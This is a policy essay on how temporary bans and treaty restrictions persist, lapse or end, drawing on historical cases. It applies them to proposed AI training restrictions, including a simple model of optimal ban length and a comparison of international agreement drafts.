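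In 1975 Parliament renewed the powers in Britain's Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974. It replaced the Act with new versions in 1976, 1984 and 1989, and from 1976 it renewed the powers annually. In 2000 the government replaced the last temporary version with a permanent Terrorism Act, which took effect in February 2001. Roy Jenkins, who had introduced the 1974 Act as Home Secretary, later wrote that he would have been horrified to learn in 1974 that the law would still exist nearly two decades later.

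The evidence on the powers was mixed. By the early 1990s the police had used them to detain about 7,000 people over Northern Irish terrorism and had released most without charge. Ministers replied that detention also produced intelligence and disrupted attacks, a claim outsiders could not easily check. Lord Shackleton reviewed the Act in 1978 and Lord Jellicoe in 1983, but ministers instructed both to accept that legislation against terrorism was still needed, so they could only suggest changes to the powers. Jellicoe recommended removing the word "temporary" from the Act's title. In 1987 another reviewer, Viscount Colville, recommended that ministers give up their power to exclude people, but the government refused.

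Renewal took little effort. A minister laid an order before Parliament, members debated it briefly, and a government with a majority could expect to win. The Labour Party voted against renewal for more than a decade from the early 1980s, but it was in opposition. After it took office in 1997, it let the exclusion power lapse, then made many of the other powers permanent.

If Congress or Parliament passed an AI law within days of a disaster and let ministers or an agency renew it by simple order, the law would probably last in the same way. An expiry date would be a more serious obstacle in the US Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance. The British powers also restricted suspects and their communities, who had little political influence, while an AI ban would restrict companies that have a lot.

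### Embryo research and the American budget

Since 1996, Congress has attached a condition, or rider, called the Dickey–Wicker Amendment to the annual health budget. It bars federal money for research in which scientists create or destroy human embryos. An expert panel had advised the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government's main funder of medical research, to pay for some of this work, but many members of Congress believed that destroying an embryo was wrong whatever the medical benefit.

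The rider formally expires with the rest of the budget at the end of the budget year, and Congress has renewed it every year. It has no other set date, and no review was promised.

Scientists derived the first human embryonic stem cells in 1998, with private money, and the cells' medical promise gave patient groups a strong reason to oppose the rider. Instead, they mostly found ways around it. Government lawyers concluded in 1999 that stem cells were not embryos, so NIH could fund work on cells that others had already extracted. A federal appeals court accepted that reading in 2011, partly because Congress had kept renewing the same words while knowing how the government interpreted them. Each renewal had therefore helped establish a narrower reading of the ban.

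A second rider, dating from December 2015, stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering any trial that would start a pregnancy with a genetically modified embryo. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out of its draft budget, but the full committee put it back within weeks. In November 2018 a Chinese scientist had announced the birth of gene-edited twins, to worldwide condemnation, and few members wanted to appear to allow the same thing in America.

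Both riders formally expire every year, but in practice they continue by default. The staff who draft the budget usually start from last year's text, and when Congress misses its deadline, the stopgap law generally extends the old conditions too. To end a rider, somebody has to publicly strike it from a bill that the whole government depends on. An AI restriction placed in an annual budget might therefore be among the hardest to remove, even though it would look like the most temporary kind possible. But a rider that only withheld federal money would do little to slow AI, because private companies pay for most of its development.

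### The pause on gain-of-function research

In one kind of gain-of-function research, virologists make viruses more transmissible or more harmful to learn which natural strains might cause a pandemic. In October 2014, after a summer of accidents with anthrax and bird flu at federal laboratories, the White House stopped new funding for such experiments on influenza and the SARS and MERS coronaviruses. It asked researchers who already had grants to pause voluntarily. These measures affected about 20 projects, and NIH later exempted roughly half of them.

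The pause had no end date but had a fairly clear condition for ending: the government had to adopt a new policy on the research. Officials commissioned a long analysis of risks and benefits and held public meetings. In 2016 the government's biosecurity advisory board concluded that only a small share of the experiments needed extra oversight, and that existing rules were not sufficient for those experiments. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services adopted a framework under which a panel would review the most dangerous proposals before NIH funded them. NIH lifted the pause the same day.

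This pause was easier to lift than the other bans, partly because the executive branch had imposed it and could end it without a vote in Congress. The virologists who wanted it lifted were also well organised, and the scientists who worried about the experiments had mostly asked for better oversight, so the framework gave both groups some of what they wanted.

The first pause may have ended too early. The panel reviewed only a handful of projects in its first five years, and federal auditors complained in 2023 that the framework did not explain when a study was risky enough to need review. After COVID-19, critics said the framework's narrow definition had let dangerous work go ahead without review. The Biden administration wrote a broader policy, due to take effect in May 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days and to suspend funding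 for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until then. NIH suspended dozens of pathogen studies that summer. The end of this pause, like that of the first, depended on officials finishing a policy, but this time they missed their deadline, which passed in September 2025.

The pause in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would end in a similar way. The experience of 2017 suggests that officials can meet such a condition, but the officials in that case had about 20 projects to deal with and controlled the money for all of them. An AI department would have to write rules for an entire industry. Even a weak review process would satisfy the bill's condition.

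### San Francisco's data center pause

In November 2026, San Francisco extended a temporary ban that directly concerned AI infrastructure. In September, the city was moving towards a 45-day pause on new data centers after a proposal for one at the Cow Palace arena (Urbano, *Data Centers*, 2026). It wanted to study the effects on electricity, water and air quality. Shortly before the renewal vote, planners published an assessment that mainly listed subjects for further research. The Board of Supervisors then voted unanimously for roughly ten more months, and Mayor Daniel Lurie signed the extension on 23 November (Focal News, *San Francisco Extends Data Center Moratorium to September 2027*, 2026).

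Renewal was the obvious choice because the supervisors had no finished study and no policy to replace the pause, and 45 days was never long enough to produce either. The schedule matches a California law that lets cities stop development for 45 days, then for another ten and a half months, then for one final year. If the city is relying on that law, it cannot extend the pause past two years in total, so its planners have a deadline. None of the older bans had such a limit.

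Many other local pauses will soon reach their end dates. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) found that by August 2026 most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause data centers, mostly while officials wrote standards. Urbano listed nine new local moratoriums in one week of September, with stated lengths from 120 days to 18 months. That same week, Woodford County, Kentucky, banned data centers permanently, and the town board of Massena, New York, rejected a moratorium. Most of the pauses are too new for a useful count of how many are extended, ended or made permanent.

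### Defaults, replacements and opponents

| Temporary measure | If nobody acted | Was a replacement ready? | Who wanted it lifted? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss GM crop ban, 2005 | It ended | No; the draft law was repeatedly late | Industry and researchers, but few farmers | Extended five times, now to the end of 2030 |
| Whaling moratorium, 1982 | It continued | Partly; a method for setting catches, but no inspection system | Whaling states, without enough votes | Still in force |
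| British terrorism powers, 1974 | They lapsed | Not until 2000 | Civil liberties groups and, from the 1980s, Labour | Renewed, then largely made permanent |
| US embryo research rider, 1996 | It lapsed on paper, but budget drafters copied it forward | No | Scientists and patient groups, who mostly worked around it | Renewed every year |
| US gain-of-function pause, 2014 | It continued | Yes, in December 2017 | Virologists | Lifted after three years; a new pause began in 2025 |
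| San Francisco data center pause, 2026 | It ended | No | Technology companies, with little local support | Extended to September 2027 |

The formal default explains surprisingly little about these outcomes. Four of the measures would have ended if nobody had acted, and all four were renewed. The gain-of-function pause would have continued if nobody had acted, but it was lifted. This is consistent with the vote arithmetic, because supporters of the four expiring measures had comfortable majorities or an easy way to renew. The default probably did matter for many years in the whaling commission, where neither side could easily get three quarters of the votes.

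The results more closely match whether a replacement was ready. Officials lifted the gain-of-function pause on the day they had a replacement, and the Swiss parliament has extended its ban partly to avoid a gap in the rules. But a replacement is often late because the people responsible for it are content with the ban. The whaling governments could have agreed on inspectors in far less than 13 years if enough of them had wanted whaling to resume. Writing the replacement rules in advance would remove one excuse for renewing an AI restriction, but it would not make governments want to end the restriction.

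Almost every measure had organised opponents, whose success depended on whether they could reach the people with the power to lift it. American virologists dealt with the agency that funded them. Japan needed votes from governments whose citizens mostly disliked whaling. AI companies would have better access to decision-makers than any of these groups, so a ban on general AI would run a greater risk of ending too early than the older cases suggest.

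These six measures cannot show how often temporary bans persist, because a five-year ban that lasts 25 years attracts more attention from scholars and journalists than one that ends on schedule. Biologists' voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments ended within about two years, and people remember it mainly because the science became important. Cannabis, which stayed in the strictest American drug category for decades, has a far larger literature than any drug rule that officials relaxed without opposition. Laws that lapsed by accident are also easy to miss. A fair estimate would require listing temporary bans as they begin and recording how each one ends. The local data center pauses offer a good chance to compile such a list, although, like New York's, they restrict buildings and not what AI can do.

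Not every renewal was a mistake. The IRA was still bombing British cities in the 1990s, so the danger behind the 1974 Act was real for most of the time it was in force, even if some of its powers did little good. Someone who thinks that killing whales or destroying human embryos is wrong has no reason to change their mind because whale stocks have recovered or a therapy looks promising. The Swiss ban is harder to defend on safety grounds after NRP 59, but a country may reasonably decide that a crop few people want to grow or eat is not worth the trouble of keeping it separate from other crops. Ethical objections to superintelligence could likewise remain after a technical solution, since some people who accepted that a system was controllable would still object to a few companies controlling it.

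## Restrictions that end too soon, and how long one should last

The temporary bans that lasted had supporters who could win every renewal. Congress has also let laws expire even though hardly any of its members wanted them to end.

### Two security laws that lapsed

For about 16 years, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required American sites holding dangerous chemicals to write security plans and accept federal inspections. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to extend the program. Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky objected when colleagues tried to pass the extension quickly, the Senate left for its summer recess, and the program's legal authority ran out on 28 July. Even two trade associations representing the regulated companies had supported renewal, according to Bulk Transporter's *Congress allows Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to expire*.

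The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which ran the program, can no longer inspect the sites or make them report their chemicals and follow their plans, according to its *Actions to Improve Chemical Facility Safety and Security*. Four months into the lapse, Murray (2023), who led the agency's chemical security work, wrote in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* that CISA had previously carried out 160 inspections a month, found security gaps in more than a third of them, and checked about 9,000 names a month against a terrorism database. Murray estimated that at least 200 more facilities had probably acquired dangerous chemicals since July, and wrote that the agency no longer had an accurate picture of where such chemicals were.

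These are counts of lost inspections and checks, and Murray reported no attack or theft. Murray thought the checks would probably have found a suspected terrorist during those four months, but this is doubtful because they had found only slightly more than ten people with possible ties to terrorism in the program's whole life. Still, the harm from a lapse is hard to measure when the lapse also ends the inspections that might have revealed it. Two years later, Congress had still not restored the program.

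The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks. The House's draft AI bill would have extended it to 2035. The law expired on 30 September 2025, as a budget dispute shut down the government, despite multiple efforts to extend it (Bloomberg Government, *Cyber Threat Information-Sharing Law Lapses as Shutdown Begins*, 2025). Congress revived it on 12 November, but only until 30 January 2026 (Inside Privacy, *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Reauthorized Through January 2026*). It lapsed again for a few days before Congress renewed it to the end of September. A stopgap budget then extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026).

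The law itself has few opponents. But Rand Paul now chairs the Senate committee responsible for it. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), he will not allow a long renewal unless Congress also bars officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. In November, 35 business groups asked Congress to put a ten-year renewal into the annual defence bill. Starks (2026) reported in *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law* that the House version contained one and the Senate version did not.

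Accounts of the damage differ. In CyberScoop's *CISA's expiration leaves a dangerous void in US cyber collaboration* (2025), an executive at a security company wrote that information sharing through formal channels had fallen by more than 70% during the first lapse, but named no dataset. A year later Michael Daniel, who leads an alliance of companies that share such information, told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change", although the uncertainty might have discouraged newcomers. Both accounts could be right, because Daniel spoke after Congress had restored the protections.

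In both cases the expiry date gave one senator leverage, and in the second what he demanded had little to do with the law. Someone could hold up the renewal of an AI restriction in the same way, probably with the backing of companies that wanted it to lapse.

### The assault weapons ban

In 1994 Congress passed a ten-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain semiautomatic guns with military-style features and of magazines holding more than ten rounds. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to attach an extension to another gun bill, then rejected the whole bill. The House never voted on an extension. President George W. Bush had supported renewal as a candidate but put no pressure on Congress, the Mail & Guardian reported. The ban expired that September, though a poll shortly before had found that 68% of Americans wanted to extend it. The gun lobby had worked for this lapse, so it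 was less of an accident than the other two, but Congress never passed a law to end the ban.

The ban's effects were still unclear when it expired. It exempted guns and magazines made before it began, including about 1.5 million assault weapons. In *An Updated Assessment of the Federal Assault Weapons Ban*, Koper, Woods and Roth (2004) found that the share of gun crimes involving assault weapons had fallen by 17% to 72% in six cities, but that criminals' use of other guns with large magazines had held steady or risen through at least the late 1990s. They could not credit the ban with any of the fall in gun violence, and predicted that renewing it would have a small effect at best. They also warned that the ban's effects were still unfolding because so many guns and magazines were exempt.

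The effects of the lapse are disputed too. A column in the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that Koper and other researchers had since found criminals using these weapons more often. In 2024 Lundberg, Fox and colleagues, in *Public Mass Shootings*, estimated that keeping the ban would have prevented up to 38 of the 95 public mass shootings between 2005 and 2022. They extended the trend from the ban's ten years across the next 18, and acknowledged that the uncertainty grows with time. Their model also used five-year averages, so neighbouring points share four years of data and the trends look more certain than they are.

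The research organisation RAND is more cautious. Its *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) reported limited evidence that banning large magazines may reduce mass shootings, and found the evidence on assault weapon bans inconclusive. NRA-ILA (2026), the National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, quoted the finding on assault weapon bans in arguing against them.

An AI restriction that exempted existing models and chips could have the same problem. Its effects would appear slowly, so lawmakers might have to vote on renewal before anyone could measure them.

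### Preparing for the end date

Before the gun ban expired, the rifle maker ArmaLite took prepaid orders for rifles to ship afterwards, but it had received only about 80, according to Capital News Service's *Gun Sellers Say Post-Ban Dash for Assault Weapons Has Not Developed* (2004). Its president said in Butterfield's *As Expiration Looms, Gun Ban's Effect Is Debated* that demand was weak because enthusiasts had been able to buy nearly identical guns all along. A ban that changes little while in force probably won't cause a rush when it ends.

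But if a ban really held back AI, developers who knew when it would end could buy chips, collect data and design their next models while they waited, then start training on the first day. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, three years of progress would make a training run on the same chips equivalent to one 27 times larger. If a developer had also tripled its chips, the factor would be 81. Progress would probably be slower under a ban, because researchers could not test their ideas at full scale, and slower still if the ban covered the research itself.

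Capability could therefore jump when the ban ended. Without a ban, companies would have built a series of intermediate models, and safety researchers could have studied each one before the next arrived. After a ban, the first new model might be far more capable than any they had studied. But the researchers would also have had several years to work on controlling such models, so a jump does not by itself mean that the ban made things worse.

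How developers prepare would depend on the ban's length. Chips lose value quickly as better ones appear, so few companies would hoard them for ten years, but many might for 18 months. Designs and training methods can accumulate for as long as research continues. Some hoarding may also happen before a ban starts. RAND's *Growing Evidence About the Effects of Gun Policies Provides Needed Information* (2020) found limited evidence that sales and prices of the affected guns and magazines rise before a ban, and Barnett warns that states expecting a global AI ban might stockpile chips to keep some computing power outside it.

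### Whether governments could restore the limit

If a restriction ended too soon, governments could try to bring it back. In *The Closing Window*, published in August 2026, Barnett examines how they could lose the ability to restrain AI at all. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns for a halt to the most advanced AI development. The paper starts from a plan in which states would forbid training runs above a set amount of computing power, gather large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, restrict research that makes training more efficient, and let other states verify their compliance.

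The paper lists 15 developments that could undermine this plan. Barnett rates four as reversible, including AI companies' political influence and states' refusal to accept inspections. Six would be difficult to reverse, such as the spread of chips to places governments cannot track. The other five would be almost impossible to reverse, including continued progress in training methods and the creation of a model that could cause a catastrophe itself or help to build another model that would.

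Running a model takes much less hardware than training it. A leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The files for the largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a cheap portable drive. Once someone has trained a dangerous model, its owner could delete every copy and still be unable to prove to a rival state that it had done so. Governments would then have to monitor small groups of chips everywhere, which is far harder than watching a few huge data centers.

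Barnett also argues that nobody will be able to recognize the point of no return in advance. No one knows how many untracked chips would be too many or, before a model is trained, what it will be able to do. Barnett therefore recommends taking early measures to keep a later restriction possible, such as tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few factories, and requiring developers to report what their models can do.

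The reversibility ratings are Barnett's judgments, and the paper does not estimate how likely each development is or when it might happen. It is about governments that have not yet restricted AI, but much of its argument also applies to a restriction that lapses. The chemical program is a small example, since the agency lost track of dangerous chemicals within months. If monitoring of AI chips ended along with the limit on training, officials who wanted to restore the limit two years later would first have to find the chips.

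### A simple model of the best length

A restriction can end too late or too soon, and a formula can represent both mistakes. The illustration below uses invented numbers and cannot be used to determine how long a real AI restriction should last.

Suppose that lawmakers must set the length of a restriction, *T* years, in advance. The danger may end in any year, for example because researchers learn to control advanced AI, and it does so at a constant rate *r*. The chance that the danger remains after *t* years is then e⁻ʳᵗ. Each year of restriction after the danger has ended causes a loss of *b*, and lifting the restriction while the danger remains causes a loss of *c*.

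On average, the restriction will last *T* − (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/*r* years longer than it needed to. The expected total cost is therefore

*L*(*T*) = *b*[*T* − (1 − e⁻ʳᵀ)/*r*] + *c*e⁻ʳᵀ

Lengthening the restriction slightly raises the first part and lowers the second. The total is smallest where the two effects balance, which is where the derivative of *L* equals zero:

*b*(1 − e⁻ʳᵀ) = *rc*e⁻ʳᵀ

Dividing both sides by *b*e⁻ʳᵀ and rearranging gives eʳᵀ = 1 + *cr*/*b*, so the best length is

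*T* = (1/*r*) ln(1 + *cr*/*b*)

In an example with *r* = 0.1 and *b* = 1, the danger lasts ten years on average. If lifting the restriction too early is as bad as ten needless years of restriction (*c* = 10), the best length is about 7 years, with a 50% chance that the danger remains when the restriction ends. If it is as bad as 100 needless years, the best length is about 24 years and the chance is 9%. At 1,000 needless years, the best length is about 46 years and the chance is 1%. People who disagree only about how bad an early end would be could therefore reasonably want restrictions of very different lengths.

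The model leaves out the harm a restriction does while the danger lasts, although patients miss out on treatments whether or not the danger is real. If each year of restriction caused a loss of *b*, the best length would be (1/*r*) ln(*cr*/*b*), or zero if that is negative. With *c* = 100 it would still be about 23 years, but with *c* = 10 it would fall from 7 years to zero.

It also leaves out learning. Lawmakers in the model choose a date and never look at the evidence again, and even the best date leaves an expected cost of *bT*, or about 24 when *c* = 100. A reviewer who knew exactly when the danger ended and could lift the restriction that day would reduce this cost to zero. Real reviewers would do worse, but a moderately reliable review could still be better than a carefully chosen date. If lawmakers can extend the restriction, the first term can also be shorter than the formula gives,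 provided they would manage to renew it.

Irreversible harm fits the model badly. The formula treats *c* as a loss from which society recovers, but nobody would be left to recover from human extinction. Someone could enter an enormous *c*, and each tenfold increase would add about 23 years, but the result would depend almost entirely on a number that nobody knows how to estimate. The rate *r* is hardly better known. A ban that stopped researchers from studying advanced systems might lower *r*, and *c* might rise with *T* if developers spent the extra years preparing for a larger jump.

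### Making an early end less likely or less harmful

A minimum term would stop a regulator from lifting a restriction in its first few years, even if companies lobbied hard. With *r* = 0.1, a three-year minimum would cause about five months of needless restriction on average, because the danger would rarely end that soon. A legislature could still repeal the law during the minimum term, so the minimum protects more against a weak regulator than against a change of government.

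A wind-down period would keep restrictions from ending suddenly. The information-sharing law had a limited wind-down, because its protections continued to cover information that companies had shared before it expired (Mayer Brown, 2025). When the federal assault weapons ban ended, seven states had laws that automatically kept the restrictions in place, according to Scripps Howard's *ASSAULT WEAPONS Sales see little change after federal ban expires*. An AI law could keep the duty to register chips for two years after the limit on training ended, or raise the limit in stages so that developers could not put all their stockpiled chips into one giant training run.

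Automatic short extensions would prevent accidental lapses. If lawmakers had not decided by the end date, the restriction would continue for six months. The number of extensions could be limited, perhaps to two, so that lawmakers would still have to vote eventually. A clause like this would have covered the six weeks in 2025 when the information-sharing law was out of force.

Short extensions also make planning difficult, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026) pointed out. After Congress first revived the information-sharing law, Cybersecurity Dive suggested that companies that had stopped sharing might not resume because the law would soon expire again. For an AI ban, though, some uncertainty could be useful, since developers who didn't know when the ban would end would have less reason to hoard chips for a particular day.

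Lawmakers could also let a regulator quickly restore a lapsed restriction, say for 90 days, if a new model failed a specified safety test. The legislature would then decide whether to keep it. Speed matters more for AI than it did for the information-sharing law. When Congress renewed that law in February 2026, it made the protections apply retroactively from the original expiry date (*Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, 2026), but renewing a restriction on AI training can't prevent training that took place during the lapse.

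A power to restore the limit would be little use unless officials still knew where the chips were and what developers were building, so monitoring would have to outlast the restriction. People who worry about entrenchment could fairly object that this keeps much of the restriction regime in place. One compromise would be to give the monitoring a later end date.

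## Duration, amendment and withdrawal rules in international agreements

A legislature that let an AI restriction lapse by mistake could pass it again alone. If governments had agreed on the restriction by treaty, they would have to negotiate again, and some might prefer to have no restriction. Lifting a treaty restriction on purpose can be just as hard, since a single government may be able to block the change.

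Four clauses largely determine how long a treaty binds its members. The duration clause sets an end date or makes the treaty permanent. The review clause requires members to meet every few years to discuss how the treaty is working, usually without the power to end it. The amendment clause sets how many members must agree before the text changes, and the withdrawal clause lets a single state leave, normally after a period of notice. *Terminating Treaties* (Helfer, 2012) compares negotiating exit terms to discussing divorce before the wedding.

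If a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) supplies the rules. The treaty ends only if all its members consent, and a state may leave alone only if the members meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies such a right. A state can also plead a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the change was unforeseen and radically transforms the obligations it still has to perform. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, finds it hard to predict what would qualify under an AI treaty, but gives as one likely case a non-member country gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. Since people already discuss that possibility, the other members could argue that they had foreseen it.

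An agreement can allow amendments without unanimity. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, two thirds of the members present and voting can approve a change to the founding statute. Two thirds of all members must then ratify it, which can take much longer. Members approved a larger board of governors in 1999, but 25 years later too few had ratified the change for it to take effect.

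A state may still have obligations under a treaty after it withdraws. More than ten members of the Energy Charter Treaty, which protects investors in energy, have left or announced that they will, because the treaty obstructs their climate policies. According to IISD's *Energy Charter Treaty survival clause* (2024), they still risk lawsuits because the treaty's survival clause protects existing investments for 20 years after a state leaves. A similar clause in an AI treaty could keep inspectors in a country's data centers for some years after the country withdraws.

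### Treaties that reached their dates

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, aims to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Its first term was 25 years, after which a majority of its members would decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 the members extended it indefinitely without a formal vote. Some states without nuclear weapons had wanted further fixed terms so that they could keep pressing the nuclear powers to disarm, but they settled for a set of disarmament principles and a stronger review process.

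The Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences have been a poor substitute for an end date. They work by consensus, and those of 2015 and 2022 ended without an agreed final document. The 2022 conference set up a working group on improving the reviews, but the group could not reach consensus, and a draft decision on the same subject failed in 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026).

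New START, which limited American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, had a stricter time limit. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years, and its terms allowed only one extension, of up to five years, even if both governments wanted more. They agreed to the full five years in 2021, days before the deadline. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no successor. An earlier gap did less damage. The original START treaty expired in December 2009, 14 months before New START took effect, and both sides promised to respect its spirit in the meantime. Fourteen months is a short time for building missiles, but it is long enough for a developer to train several generations of AI models.

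The Madrid Protocol, which bans mining in Antarctica, took effect in 1998 and has no end date, although the ban is often said to expire in 2048. Until 2048, the states with decision-making power over Antarctic affairs can change the protocol only by unanimous agreement. After that, changes become easier to propose because any of these states can call a conference. A majority of members at the conference can adopt a change if that majority includes three quarters of the 26 states that had decision-making power in 1991. The change takes effect only after three quarters of the current decision-making states have ratified it, including all 26, so each of the 26 can still block it. The ban also stays until a binding system for regulating mining is in force. If an adopted change has not taken effect within three years, any member may leave with two years' notice.

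The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argued in *Loosening the Ties That Bind* (2001) that states choose limited terms when they are unsure how an agreement will divide its benefits. A government that fears a bad bargain is more willing to sign if it can renegotiate after seeing the treaty at work. Renegotiation is burdensome, so the first term should be long enough for governments to learn how the treaty works in practice. Her main case was the NPT, which the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to be permanent. West Germany and Italy, worried about their civilian nuclear industries, pushed for a limited term. In a later study of a random sample of treaties, she found limited terms more often where this uncertainty was high.

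In her model, a limited term is less useful when governments cannot separate the treaty's effects from those of other events, because they then learn little. After five years without a disaster under a ban on superintelligence, governments would know more about the ban's costs and about cheating, but not whether the ban had prevented one. A limited term might still persuade a hesitant government to sign.

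### MIRI's two drafts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works, has drafted two versions of an international ban. Both would run indefinitely, with a review conference every three years, and would forbid training a model with more than 10²⁴ computing operations, somewhat less than developers used for models near the leading edge in 2025. They differ most in who could change the rules.

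The older draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its main text can be amended only if a third of the member states support considering the proposal and none then votes against it. A 15-member Executive Council can speed up the process by recommending an amendment, which then passes unless any state rejects it within 90 days.

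The training limit is much easier to change. The treaty agency's technical staff can propose a new figure, and the council can approve it by a majority of the members present and voting. The council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. Its quorum is ten, so six votes could raise the limit even if both the United States and China objected. The ban on superintelligence would remain, and "fundamental revisions" to an article's purpose need an amendment. A state that lost the vote would surely claim that a large increase was a fundamental revision, but its complaint would go back to the same council under the dispute procedure.

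*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would give two governments most of the power to change the agreement. In the revised draft, published in November, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and according to MIRI's *Summary*, it may never grow. Both must agree to any active decision, and without agreement nothing changes. An amendment takes effect once the council agrees. Other members can suggest amendments and attend the reviews but have no vote. A technical body can change the training limit and many definitions, but either government can veto its changes.

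The head of the technical body can also change the limit immediately when waiting would be a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so either government could undo an emergency tightening by withholding its approval. Scher and colleagues argue that involving few governments makes the agreement flexible, and that consensus protects it from short-term pressure to weaken it. Both arguments are sound while the two governments cooperate, but if cooperation broke down, the limit would stay where it was, even if better training methods had made it too loose.

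Critics, including supporters of a rival proposal called Plan A, object that the MIRI agreement has no exit plan. Scher and colleagues suggest conditions for lifting the restrictions, but they leave the details open and do not require either government to accept them. Defenders reply that the agreement creates a body that can relax the rules, and that officials who have seen the evidence will make a better decision than anyone drafting the text now. This is a fair answer to who decides, but it does not help if the two governments disagree. If the United States thought development had become safe and China did not, the ban would continue until one of them gave way or withdrew.

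A state would gain very little by leaving. Both drafts require 12 months' notice and a declaration that "extraordinary events" have jeopardized the country's supreme interests, a phrase from older arms treaties. During that year the state must hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making equipment. The remaining members could still sabotage or bomb its facilities if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These terms might bind a small country, but the United States and China seem less likely to ship their chips abroad on the way out. Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that they left out of the draft, such as switches that would let each power permanently disable the other's chips.

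Plan A, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, relies on a threat of that kind. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* calls it a wish list and a road map. The United States and China would make their AI work visible to each other, and each could destroy the other's data centers but would lose its own as a result. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* questions whether either would do it. If the United States broke the deal, China could wreck both countries' data centers, which would certainly do enormous damage to its own economy, or keep them and race. The United States could also copy its models elsewhere before the destruction began.

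Plan A lacks a set procedure for resolving disagreements. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) cites a part of the plan's scenario in which American and Chinese regulators disagree over an AI that learns on the job. The American president telephones Xi Jinping, and the two threaten each other until they reach a bargain. The critic wanted a procedure that would apply before the leaders resorted to threats. Someone from Plan A's side replied that the group had debated how much structure to impose, would gladly adopt a better arrangement, and thought even a loose deal was better than none. The critic suspected that no better arrangement was available, because any rule for breaking a tie between two rivals will look unacceptable to one of them. MIRI's revised draft avoids this problem by keeping the ban in place when there is a tie, which suits whichever government is more worried.

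### Finke's five-year agreement

Finke's July 2026 paper is about the terms for ending a hypothetical agreement between China and the members of NATO to cap the computing power used in AI training. It assumes that some weaker countries stay outside it and that no signatory can switch off another's chips.

Finke surveyed four treaties on nuclear weapons and missiles (the NPT, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, the original START treaty and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons), along with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 and the Biological Weapons Convention. The survey also covered environmental agreements: the Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, its Montreal Protocol and the Paris Agreement. None of them lists conditions for deciding that the treaty has achieved its purpose and can end. They mostly set out how a dissatisfied state may leave. The required notice ranges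 from three months, in the NPT and the Biological Weapons Convention, to two years in the naval treaty. Finke gives six months for the NPT, but Article X of that treaty requires three.

States have used the exit clauses in treaties. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and has withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003, but many members do not recognise that withdrawal. Under the Washington Naval Treaty, notice from any one state would end the limits for all parties, and Japan gave notice in 1934.

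Finke judges possible conditions for relaxing an AI agreement by four criteria. Accuracy is how well a condition tracks the real danger, even when companies try to meet it only on paper or opponents of AI try to stop anyone from meeting it. Verifiability is whether all signatories can tell that the condition has been met. Preservation of sovereignty is how much control each state keeps, and precedent is whether earlier treaties have used the condition successfully. Finke ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s.

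| Condition for relaxing the limits | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enough progress in preparedness (safety research and society's ability to cope) | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| No harmful incidents involving AI | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A joint worldwide AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| No condition in the text | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
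| A set end date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| One state withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| Conditions specified later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

These ratings are one researcher's judgments and are not always consistent. The paper's text rates the precedent for having no condition as low, while its table rates it as medium. The reasons behind the ratings are more useful than the ratings themselves. A fixed time limit scores low on accuracy because developers who expect the agreement to lapse will prepare for its expiry. An expert council could judge progress in preparedness, but governments might weigh unemployment against extinction differently from the experts, and would resent the loss of control. Making relaxation depend on a global AI project would give great influence to any state whose participation the agreement required, because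 that state could keep the ban in force by not joining.

Finke recommends that the agreement end after five years. During that time a new organisation would draw up conditions for relaxing the limits, which would need the signatories' approval. If the signatories could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Once they agreed, the computing limit would rise in steps. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, which committed states to studying the ozone layer and left the controls on chemicals to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Finke reverses the order, so that the signatories accept restrictions first and decide later about lifting them.

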